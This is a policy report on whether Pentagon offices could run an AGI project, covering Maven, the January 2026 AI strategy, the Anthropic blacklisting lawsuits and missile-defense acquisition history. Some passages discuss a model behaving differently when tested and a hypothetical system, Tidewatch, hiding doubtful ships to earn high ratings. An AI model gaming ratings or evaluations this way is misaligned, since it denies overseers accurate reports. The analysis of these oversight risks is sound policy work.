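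The Maven Smart System is used for much more dangerous work. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on a single map. In 2024, Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. An officer can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using the software needed about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

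Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 Feinberg ordered the imagery agency to hand its share of Maven's oversight to the AI office, and he made Maven a program of record. The budget also grew. DefenseScoop (2026) found that planned spending on the Pentagon's joint command software rose from about $103 million in 2025 to $240 million in 2026, and that the department asked for more than $2 billion for 2027. The department expects to ask for another $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. The AI office may not keep Maven, because Feinberg also told Michael to consider a separate command-and-control office as its "permanent home".

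These systems give the office many people who want what it makes, which DARPA lacked with its land vehicle. They would also expose an AGI project to severe mission pressure. If a new model could help commanders plan strikes, the officials holding it back for alignment tests would also be responsible for Maven, and people at war would be pressing them to release it.

### No large model of its own

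All the chatbots on GenAI.mil are commercial products. Claude, through Palantir, has supplied the language functions in Maven, and the imagery agency produced vision models for it. Before the renaming, the CDAO's website listed seven priority projects and two programs. These included AI agents for battle management, combat simulations and new ways of using drones, but none involved training a general-purpose model.

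In December 2025, Michael said the office would concentrate on working with the big AI companies to deliver their models quickly in forms suited to the Pentagon. He named Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google, and said they were investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in research, data centers and chips. He also responded to the trouble with Anthropic as a buyer would. He told an audience in June that the department would always have two or three suppliers, MeriTalk reported.

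The office's computing power is hard to compare exactly with a frontier laboratory's, because public documents don't seem to include a count of its chips. The department's AI chips are in "fragmented, disconnected" clusters that various offices bought as they needed them, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Training a frontier model requires a huge number of chips working together, so scattered clusters would be of little use even if the total number of chips were large.

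To change this, the department asked Congress for $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal 2027, more than six times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. The money would pay for regional computing centers, portable equipment for troops and "a strategic training core". That phrase is the closest the budget comes to a plan for training large models, but the budget overview does not explain what the core would train or put the AI office in charge of it.

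A related $29.5 billion plan, called the AI Arsenal, would build data centers secure enough for highly classified work and fill them with government-owned chips, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. These data centers would meet one of Aschenbrenner's main conditions for protecting a model's weights. They would also remove the best practical argument for leaving training to the companies, which is that only the companies have the computing power to do it.

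The $46 billion depends on a special $350 billion budget bill, whose passage was in doubt by June 2026. Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the subcommittee that handles defense spending, said another such bill was "really not an option". In its other department-wide AI requests, the Pentagon asked for more money to apply existing AI ($6.8 billion) than for advanced research and development ($2.2 billion), according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

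### Missing names after the renaming

In September 2026 the office's website listed nine leaders, including the directors of Maven and of the department's main data platform. By late November, after the renaming, the site listed only Stanley and his deputy, Andrew Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was running Maven. An anonymous source told her that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, listed as Maven's director on the old site, no longer had the job and that several other senior posts were empty.

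When the department announced the new name, it promised that programs would continue "uninterrupted", and Stanley said in a statement carried by Newsroom America that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI startup, accepted that new teams reorganize, but said the question of who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". A shorter web page doesn't prove that anyone has left, and the department may have security reasons for withholding names. But the office currently won't say who directs its most important program, and Congress and the public would need to know who could stop an AGI training run.

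### Could it own an AGI project?

The office has some advantages. Section 238 lets it develop AI as well as buy it, and Harrigan's amendment would put it in charge of preparing for AGI. It already works with most of the companies that a contractor-led project would need. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), it can also order other parts of the department to release data to any cleared user with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses must justify this to Michael within seven days. Cleared alignment researchers could use that power to find out how people were using a model and where it had gone wrong.

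The shortage of qualified people is a serious but not decisive objection, since any Pentagon office would have to hire frontier researchers from the companies. Turnover is more worrying. Martell, Plumb and Matty all left within about two years of starting, and Matty left for another urgent program. An alignment team that persuaded one chief to accept a burdensome safeguard might have to persuade the next one a few months later.

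The office's definition of success would be harder to change. Its stated mission is to speed up "adoption", and Hegseth told Stanley's team to measure how fast its main projects were deploying AI and to report every month. The office's website lists among its achievements a drone program that went from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. The office also aims for trust, which it defines as secure and responsible systems with people making the final decisions. But in the alignment crisis that Aschenbrenner imagines, the researchers ask for a three-month delay, about as long as the drone program took to go from development to use.

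The office's leadership titles also suggest that assurance has become less of a priority. An organization chart from CDAO (2025) shows a deputy for "Acquisition & Assurance", so one of the most senior officials was responsible for checking systems as well as buying them. None of the nine leadership titles on the office's website in September 2026 includes assurance. Three of the deputies were responsible for groups of users, in warfighting, intelligence and office work, and a fourth for strategy, governance and partnerships. The office still has a legal duty to develop a standard assessment for AI models. Someone below these leaders may well do the checking, but a junior official would be less likely to win an argument about a delay.

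Congress could try to fix these problems by giving the office a large budget, several hundred researchers, and a chief who serves a fixed term and reports directly to the Secretary. That would mean building most of a new organization. The existing office would contribute its contracts and legal powers, but also a staff whose job has been to get AI into use quickly. It would make more sense for the office to remain the project's customer and for someone else to decide when a model is ready to hand over.

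## The January 2026 AI strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

Making the AI office only a customer, and having someone else decide when a model is ready, would go against the department's current strategy. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to adopt AI faster and listed testing among the possible obstacles. Seven weeks later he blacklisted Anthropic, one of the department's main AI suppliers, after the company refused to allow two uses of its model Claude. An AGI project would face the same mission pressure from the Secretary as well as from commanders.

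### Seven projects and a 30-day deadline

In the strategy, a six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth describes military AI as a race and calls for an "AI-first" force. His plan centers on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Have elite units and technology companies find new ways of fighting with and against AI |
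| Agent Network | Warfighting | Use AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up combat simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deter adversaries with changing pressure instead of fixed military postures |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Give three million staff access to leading AI models |
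| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents for office work quickly |

The project leaders had six months to reach a first demonstration by the intended users. Every service, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects that would follow the same approach. The AI office ranks them all by speed and impact. Demonstration dates led the builders of DARPA's land vehicle to neglect general vision research, and the six-month deadline could have a similar effect. But Hegseth wanted future users to take part, as naval officers did in DARPA's more successful program in Hawaii.

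He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. This is understandable, since a year-old model may be far worse than its successor. But the department checks new models before installing them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude with realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of people. Thirty days leaves little time for that, and even less for finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. The department has already fallen short of the target's intent, since Grok reached GenAI.mil about seven months late.

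Hegseth listed testing and certification as possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also told Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office in 2025.

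Such a board could be useful, since overlapping security reviews can keep a harmless program off a network for months, and somebody should have the power to end them. For an AGI project, however, the board would make internal safety rules too easy to waive. If department policy barred a training run from continuing until the alignment team had finished its tests, Michael's board could waive that rule at its next monthly meeting, unless Congress had put it in a statute, as Congress did with the standard assessment for AI models.

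### What Hegseth meant by "imperfect alignment"

In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth asked officials to accept the view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI researcher would naturally take this to mean the department should field models even if they do not reliably do what people intend. That would be a striking instruction from the head of a department that might own an AGI.

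Hegseth may instead have been telling officials not to wait until everybody agreed. Officials often use "alignment" for agreement among offices and plans, and he uses related words in that sense twice elsewhere in the memo. He describes his order as "aligned with" the President's AI plan and wants existing guidance to match his directives. The sentences around the disputed one are about how fast the department learns and adopts new tools, and he never discusses models that pursue goals of their own.

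The bureaucratic meaning fits the rest of the memo somewhat better, but Hegseth did not define "alignment", so a manager who wanted to overrule an alignment team could quote the sentence whichever meaning Hegseth intended. If he did mean the alignment of models, his comparison may be right for many current uses, such as filling in travel forms, where a chatbot's mistake wastes someone's afternoon. The comparison gets worse as models become more capable, and he did not say when officials should stop relying on it.

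### Two uses that Anthropic refused

By July 2025 the AI office had agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov. The department had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put a model on classified networks, and that the military reportedly used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

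Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for these customers, allowing them to use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, for example. But the contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would choose and attack targets without human involvement.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded emails and draft contract language from December to March. During these talks, Hegseth's memo gave the department 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

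Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He thought AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of a person's life, making surveillance possible on a scale that existing law had never addressed. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He accepts in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that such weapons may prove critical to national defense, but argues that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them. He says the department did not accept his offer to work with it on making them more reliable.

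### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

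Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast pointed out that the United States was at war with Iran by the following morning.

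Other agencies quickly obeyed the President. The Treasury and State Departments dropped Claude, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used it. This weakens the case for choosing a civilian agency merely to protect an AGI project from such a dispute, since the same President would be in charge of that agency.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Within days the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

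Because of mission pressure, the department's leaders wanted no restrictions on a tool they might need in a war, but they also needed it too much to switch it off at once. They therefore kept using a product they had officially called an unacceptable risk. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills.

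### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the department had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges to actions under each law go to a different court. It filed the first in the federal district court in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand.

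Lin also found that the main technical fear in Michael's memo was wrong. After delivering a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. To change Claude's behavior, the company has to train a new model, which the department tests before use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government had conceded by the time of the ruling that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The government argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic not to interfere with its future models.

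The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that was more sympathetic to the department from the start. On April 8 it declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing the military's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 a panel upheld the exclusion two to one.

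The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case refers to "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed the President's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings as well as the formal label. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

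But the judges also read much of the same history differently. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI. The majority noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the department unsure that Claude would work "as needed and intended".

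Lin gave these incidents much less weight. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive made a remark to another contractor, and Amodei had told the department before the blacklisting that the company did not object to that use.

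On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the petition was pending and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in effect.

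### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favor of human responsibility for the use of force. In a memo to staff that the press obtained, Amodei called the deal's technical safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about them. As a competitor who had just lost a customer, he may have been biased, but he had also spent three months negotiating over the same clause.

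OpenAI and xAI joined Google on GenAI.mil after Hegseth's deadline for adding "any lawful use" to AI contracts. If officials followed his memo, all three companies have presumably accepted the clause for that work. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

The department therefore got what it wanted from other companies without persuading Anthropic. With four suppliers, one company's refusal could not determine what the military did. Anthropic's refusal might have done so if the other three had also refused, or if Claude had been much better than any other available model. An AGI project would probably produce only one model that far ahead at first, so its maker's refusal would matter much more.

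### Who should decide what the military may do with AI

Hegseth argues that elected officials and their appointees, not "unelected tech executives", should make military decisions within the law. The appeals court majority in Washington agreed, writing that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Voters can remove a President, and Congress can investigate a Secretary, but neither can dismiss Amodei. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* asks what standard should determine which uses are acceptable if the law doesn't.

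There is also the practical argument that no commander would want to depend on a call to a supplier during an attack. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the related point that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two contractual limits, but a contractual limit alone can make a commander hesitate.

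Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons is partly a manufacturer's warning. A helicopter maker publishes the altitude above which its aircraft shouldn't fly, and nobody regards this as a veto over military operations. Anthropic knows how its models fail, and it would share the blame if one killed the wrong people. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges the government could stop buying Claude if the model did not meet its needs.

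The helicopter comparison does not fit surveillance nearly as well. Anthropic could be right that the law has fallen behind the technology, and better engineering would not remove that objection, since a more reliable Claude would make mass surveillance easier. How much the state should know about its citizens is a political judgment, and a company has a weak claim to make it for the country, though it has a good claim to decide what it will sell.

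The department's insistence on the clause is a little puzzling, because it said it did not conduct mass surveillance of Americans. It may have cared about the principle, or wanted to allow for uses nobody could yet foresee. "Lawful" is a less definite limit than it sounds, because the executive branch has lawyers who interpret the law in secret. According to Stratechery, the NSA's interpretations of surveillance law have been aggressive and creative.

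Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argues that a Cabinet secretary and a chief executive should not settle these limits between themselves. A law would bind the department whichever company supplied the model, and even if the department built its own. Congress is considering several such limits, including Foushee's proposed bans and new rules on autonomous weapons, but it moves slowly and often leaves military details to the executive. It still has the best claim of the three possible authorities to set limits for an AGI the Pentagon owned, because it could act before the model existed.

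### A limit on use does not align a model

The dispute was mainly about what people may tell a model to do, whereas alignment is about what the model then does. Solving one problem does not solve the other. A perfectly obedient model could track every protester in a city if its owner asked it to, and a badly aligned model could do harm while performing a task that everyone considers lawful and harmless.

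Suppose a future version of Tidewatch learned to leave doubtful ships out of its reports because officers rated it highly when it raised few alarms. No usage policy would help, because the Navy would be using the software as the contract allowed and nobody would have asked it to hide ships. Only testing and better training could reveal and correct the problem.

Claude's safeguards are separate in much the same way. Anthropic trains the commercial version to follow human values and intentions, runs software that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has no software that can interrupt its users. It records risk scores for their prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two disputed limits were in the usage policy, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the department's systems.

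The two problems partly overlap. Amodei had doubts about autonomous weapons partly because he was unsure Claude would do what its users meant. His concern that it might collect more data than they wanted came partly from the same doubt. Those worries could shrink as alignment improves. The judges in Washington counted Claude's training in values as one of three kinds of restriction on its use. The department worried that Anthropic might secretly train later models to act on the company's "moral and policy judgments" instead of the military's instructions.

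That worry complicates the usual definition of alignment, which refers to what both developers and users intend. With Claude, the developer and the user wanted different things. The department would settle the disagreement in the user's favor, within the law. Hegseth's memo also bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. But developers use similar training methods to give a model a political slant, to make it refuse dangerous requests and to make it honest with its supervisors. An official who ordered engineers to remove a political slant could easily weaken the model's refusals and honesty too, unless someone who understood the training could tell them apart.

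### If the department held the model

The department had close to an owner's control over its use of Claude, since Anthropic could not interfere with a delivered model or watch how the department used it. But the department had no control over training, and its remaining complaint was about what Anthropic might do there. If it owned an AGI project, it could choose the training goals, inspect the data and keep earlier versions for comparison, and it would not have to worry that a hostile supplier had planted something in the next model.

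The department still couldn't be sure that the model hadn't learned something nobody planted, because owning a neural network does not make it easy to understand. The dispute gives the Pentagon's future alignment researchers a useful argument. The department excluded a supplier partly because it was not sure that a model would work as intended, so it could hardly dismiss the same doubt as trivial when its own staff raised it. Commanders want software that obeys them, but the researchers would have more trouble persuading them if a model seemed obedient in every test and only the researchers thought the tests were inadequate.

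The department would also lose its outside critic. Anthropic's refusal made the government explain itself, though it did not stop the military from using AI as it wished, since other companies were ready to supply it. Two courts examined the case, and Lin published parts of the emails and of Michael's memo. She pointed out that the department's regulations required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, whereas the recommendation to Hegseth relied on an analysis from the chief information officer. The department conceded that it had made procedural errors, which few people outside the government would have known about without the lawsuit.

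Private ownership would not guarantee such a refusal either. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take what Anthropic would not sell. He did not carry out the threat, but a future secretary could. A company that ran the AGI project under contract might have some leverage before it signed, but it would have very little once it had accepted "any lawful use" and handed over the model.

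The remaining objections would have to come from inside the department. Michael's role in the dispute suggests that this could be difficult. He negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memo that justified excluding it and was told to set up the board that waives internal rules. Under the present arrangement, he would also oversee an AGI project at either DARPA or the AI office. An alignment researcher on that project could complain to the inspector general or to Congress if secrecy rules allowed it but, unlike Anthropic, would have no product to withhold.

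## Missile defense: a Pentagon agency freed from the acquisition rules

Objections from inside the department carry more weight when a rule requires someone to answer them. Many of those rules are part of the acquisition process, and a Secretary in a hurry would probably exempt an AGI project from much of it. In 2002 the department exempted the new Missile Defense Agency from the usual requirements and reviews. In 2004 the agency began putting interceptors against long-range missiles into silos, although that model had not yet hit a target in a test. The agency was still repairing its early interceptors many years later.

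### What the ordinary rules demand

A major weapon program starts with an approved requirement and then must pass three decision points, called milestones. At Milestone A an official allows the program to develop the technology, at Milestone B to design a product, and at Milestone C to begin production. For the costliest programs, this official sits outside the program office and can refuse. Before the later decisions, a Pentagon cost office normally prepares its own estimate, and engineers from outside the program judge whether the technology is ready. The program commits to a cost, a schedule and a level of performance, and reports to Congress on how well it is meeting them. The law also requires an operational test before full production.

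Most of these steps are sensible, but together they take a long time. The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in July 2026 that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. An AGI project that began in 2027 and took that long would finish in 2039.

In *Reorganization of the Missile Defense Program*, Kadish (2002), the Air Force general who was the missile agency's first director, gave Congress two reasons for the slowness. He said that officials review a program when it reaches a milestone, so years can pass between reviews. He also said that officers write requirements long before anybody uses the weapon, and the threat may have changed by then. In June 2026 GAO added that the department often measures success by money spent instead of capability delivered. But some of the 12 years comes from difficult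 engineering and some from managers who promised too much at the start, and an exemption from the paperwork would not remove either problem.

### The exemption of January 2002

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld granted the exemption on January 2, 2002, in the memo that turned an existing missile defense organization into an agency. Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002) reports that commanders would not have to spell out requirements for the agency's weapons, the agency would not have to report on program schedules and costs, and the Pentagon's test office would not oversee many of its tests. Pete Aldridge, the under secretary for acquisition, said the purpose was to spare the agency intrusive paperwork and overlapping requests for information.

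Rumsfeld postponed many of the rules until a system was mature enough for a military service to take over, as Chaplain (2020) told Congress on GAO's behalf in *Missile Defense*. The agency always had to follow ordinary contracting rules, so it never had the freedom that Groves had during the war.

Kadish denied that he had escaped oversight. A council under the deputy secretary could stop, slow or speed up his work, and he had met it six times since the previous summer. The test office sat on a group that advised him. He also argued that nobody could write a sensible requirement for technology that did not yet exist, just as nobody five years earlier could have listed all the uses of the internet. The agency would build what the technology allowed, in two-year blocks, and revise its goals as it learned.

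His argument about requirements applies even better to AGI, but builders who can revise a goal can also lower it. *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, by the watchdog group POGO, objected that the agency had dropped the technical requirements a weapon must normally meet before operational testing and purchase. Nearly two decades later, GAO's *Missile Defense* (2021) found that the department still relied on the agency to set its own operational-level requirements. In an AGI project run this way, alignment researchers would struggle to show that a model had fallen short, because the managers who wanted to use it would also decide what it had to achieve.

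### Fielding before testing

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin deploying interceptors in 2004. Within months, GAO warned that the 2004 date could push the program off track early and do lasting harm, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020).

The weapon has to hit a warhead in space, which is very difficult. Satellites detect a missile launch, radars track the objects it releases, and a rocket carries a device called a kill vehicle into space. The kill vehicle has to pick out the warhead from decoys and debris and hit it directly, because it destroys the warhead by collision alone. The two collide at a combined speed of up to 10 kilometers per second.

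To meet the President's date, the agency developed the technology while designing, testing and producing the interceptor, a practice called concurrency. According to GAO's 2012 audit *Missile Defense*, the agency installed the first interceptor in 2004 but did not hit a target with that version until 2006. Engineers changed the design almost continuously during production, so the interceptors in the silos differed from one another. In 2011 the agency's director described them to Congress as "more akin to prototypes than production representative missiles".

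By then the agency had repeated the mistake. In 2004, before it had finished developing the first version, it approved production of a second, designed mainly to replace obsolete parts. It took delivery of 12 of these interceptors and tested two, in January and December 2010. Both missed. The first lacked a lockwire, which keeps a fastener from working loose, because somebody at the factory had left it out. The second test exposed a design flaw in the unit that measures the kill vehicle's motion. Investigators concluded that ground tests could not reproduce the conditions in which the kill vehicle has to work.

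The agency had expected to prove the new version with a single flight for $236 million. By February 2012 it estimated the cost at close to $1 billion, not counting repairs to the interceptors it already had.

| Item | Cost or estimate |
|---|---|
| First test, January 2010 (missed) | $236 million |
| Second test, December 2010 (missed) | $240 million |
| Extra flight to check the redesign, without an intercept | $141 million |
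| Third attempt at an intercept | $269 million |
| Investigation of the failures | $91 million |
| Refitting the ten remaining interceptors | About $180 million |

The older interceptors also needed work, at $14 million to $24 million each. The agency had wanted the second version ready in fiscal 2009, but did not hit a target with it until June 2014. From 2006 to 2023, the system as a whole hit its target in seven of ten intercept tests, excluding one in which the target failed. That is a respectable record for such a hard task, but ten tests are few for a fleet that in 2020 contained 44 interceptors with three different kill vehicles. The agency also kept postponing tests. By Chaplain's count, it carried out only 37 percent of its planned missile defense tests on schedule between 2010 and 2019.

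Concurrency also makes stopping expensive. After the second miss, the agency halted deliveries, but to keep the production line open it let the contractor continue making parts unrelated to the failure and ordered upgrades to older interceptors. An AGI project that paused a training run would have idle chips and restless engineers, and its managers would be tempted to give them work that came close to continuing the run.

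The deadline probably did more damage than the exemption. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2006 audit, found that the agency fielded its first defenses faster than planned, but with fewer interceptors and other equipment than promised and at about $1 billion over its $6.7 billion goal. The same exempt agency was more careful with systems it did not have to field, such as an airborne laser. It proved their technology before committing to more development, so its managers knew how to work in that order. But when the President set a date for the first defenses, the exemption meant that no outside official had to approve the decision to abandon it.

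### Was an unproven shield worth having?

The agency argues that an early, limited shield was worth more than a proven one that came too late. Kadish told Congress that the country could not know which enemy would have which missile, or when, and that it should be ready to deploy a "limited but effective capability" and improve it over time. He pointed out that the B-52 bombers flying over Afghanistan in 2001 were very different from the ones that left the factory five decades earlier. Despite its criticism, GAO accepted that concurrency was probably the only way to meet the dates presidents had set.

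This is a reasonable argument about insurance. If a missile is heading for Los Angeles, an interceptor that works half the time is much better than none, and commanders can fire several at once. An enemy who can't be sure the shield will fail may also be less willing to attack. An interceptor that doesn't work is also mostly harmless while it sits in its silo.

The argument depends on how urgent the threat was. North Korea did not successfully test a missile that could reach the United States until 2017. A program that began in 2002 and took today's average of 12 years would have finished in 2014, so the agency might have had time to do the work in the usual order, though nobody could have known that in 2002.

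It also depends on whether leaders understood how little capability they had bought. In 2016 the Pentagon's test office said the system could defend the country against a limited attack from North Korea or Iran. But GAO concluded that flight tests were "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Shield Still Has Much to Prove*. The test office also reported for more than a decade that it could not quantify the system's effectiveness. A president who thought the system was reliable might take risks in a crisis that a better-informed one would avoid.

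### Warnings about a replacement

The agency's next attempt began more carefully. In 2015 it started work on a redesigned kill vehicle to replace the earlier ones, and planned to decide on production only after the relevant flight tests. But when North Korea's missiles improved, the agency sped up the program by overlapping development with production and cutting the number of flight tests, which removed the protection it had built into the schedule.

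Several Pentagon offices had already raised serious concerns about the design. The department's cost office recommended developing alternatives for some components until tests had confirmed that the main design worked. The agency refused because this would take longer and probably delay the first deliveries. Experts inside and outside the program also warned that certain parts might not perform as required. Defense News' *Canceled missile defense warhead's cost tripled, schedule slipped despite numerous warnings* (2020) reports that estimated costs rose by more than 230 percent between 2015 and 2019. The Pentagon canceled the program in August 2019 because of technical problems.

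The agency later told GAO that it had managed the risks actively and had known about the difficulties until it became clear that the contractor could not overcome them. That may be true, but when specialists had doubts and proposed a precaution, the managers turned it down because it would probably delay deliveries. When a foreign rival advanced, the managers cut back testing as well. This episode is the closest in the agency's history to what alignment researchers might face. However, the specialists were warning about parts that engineers could measure on a bench, and alignment researchers usually can't point to anything so measurable.

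The Pentagon responded by taking back some of the agency's freedom. In 2020 it gave the under secretary for acquisition the power to decide whether the agency's major programs could move from one phase to the next, and required independent cost estimates. The Department of Defense's *Missile Defense System Acquisition Policy* (2025) formally canceled Rumsfeld's memo while keeping "nonstandard approaches" to requirements and acquisition. The under secretary makes the main decisions about large hardware programs, but the agency's director decides when a system that is mostly software may enter product development.

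Even under more supervision, the agency again planned to overlap design and production. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) found the overlap in plans for the latest interceptor, which the Pentagon wants in the field by 2028. An independent Pentagon review had identified several high risks in 2022, but the agency disputed important parts of the review. GAO made five recommendations for reducing risk and improving efficiency, and the department rejected four.

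### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon loosened the acquisition rules for other programs while it was tightening its control of missile defense. In January 2020 it replaced its single main acquisition process with six pathways for different kinds of program, according to HSToday's *DOD's Drive to Deliver Capabilities Faster Increases Importance of Program Knowledge*. One pathway is for rapid prototyping and fielding, which should take no more than five years. Its results so far resemble the missile agency's. Nearly half of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, according to ExecutiveGov's account of GAO's July 2026 assessment.

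Hegseth went further in 2025. In March he made the default for software the software pathway, which expects teams to deliver working software quickly and improve it in use. In August he ended the process in which a council of senior officers approved the services' requirements. In November he told the services to put related programs under portfolio executives with more authority to trade performance for speed. Congress wrote its own changes into the 2026 defense policy act, drawing on two bills, the SPEED and FoRGED Acts.

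Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, calls those two bills transformational and the proposals for 2027 more modest. She also finds that lawmakers worry the Pentagon is not using the flexibility it already has. The Senate's version of the 2027 bill would add many reporting requirements and restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives. Congress evidently wants both faster acquisition and more information about it.

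These reforms spread part of the missile agency's freedom across the department, mostly its freedom from slow and detailed requirements. They are not a general exemption, since programs must still follow contracting law, for example, and major weapons still need an operational test. A few favored programs continue to get the broadest freedom, and the best example is Golden Dome, the new missile defense effort, managed by General Michael Guetlein. *Guetlein given direct line to deputy secretary as Golden Dome effort* (Sherman, 2025) reports that he answers directly to the deputy secretary, outside the usual chain. At an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator told Guetlein that he had received "extraordinary authorities".

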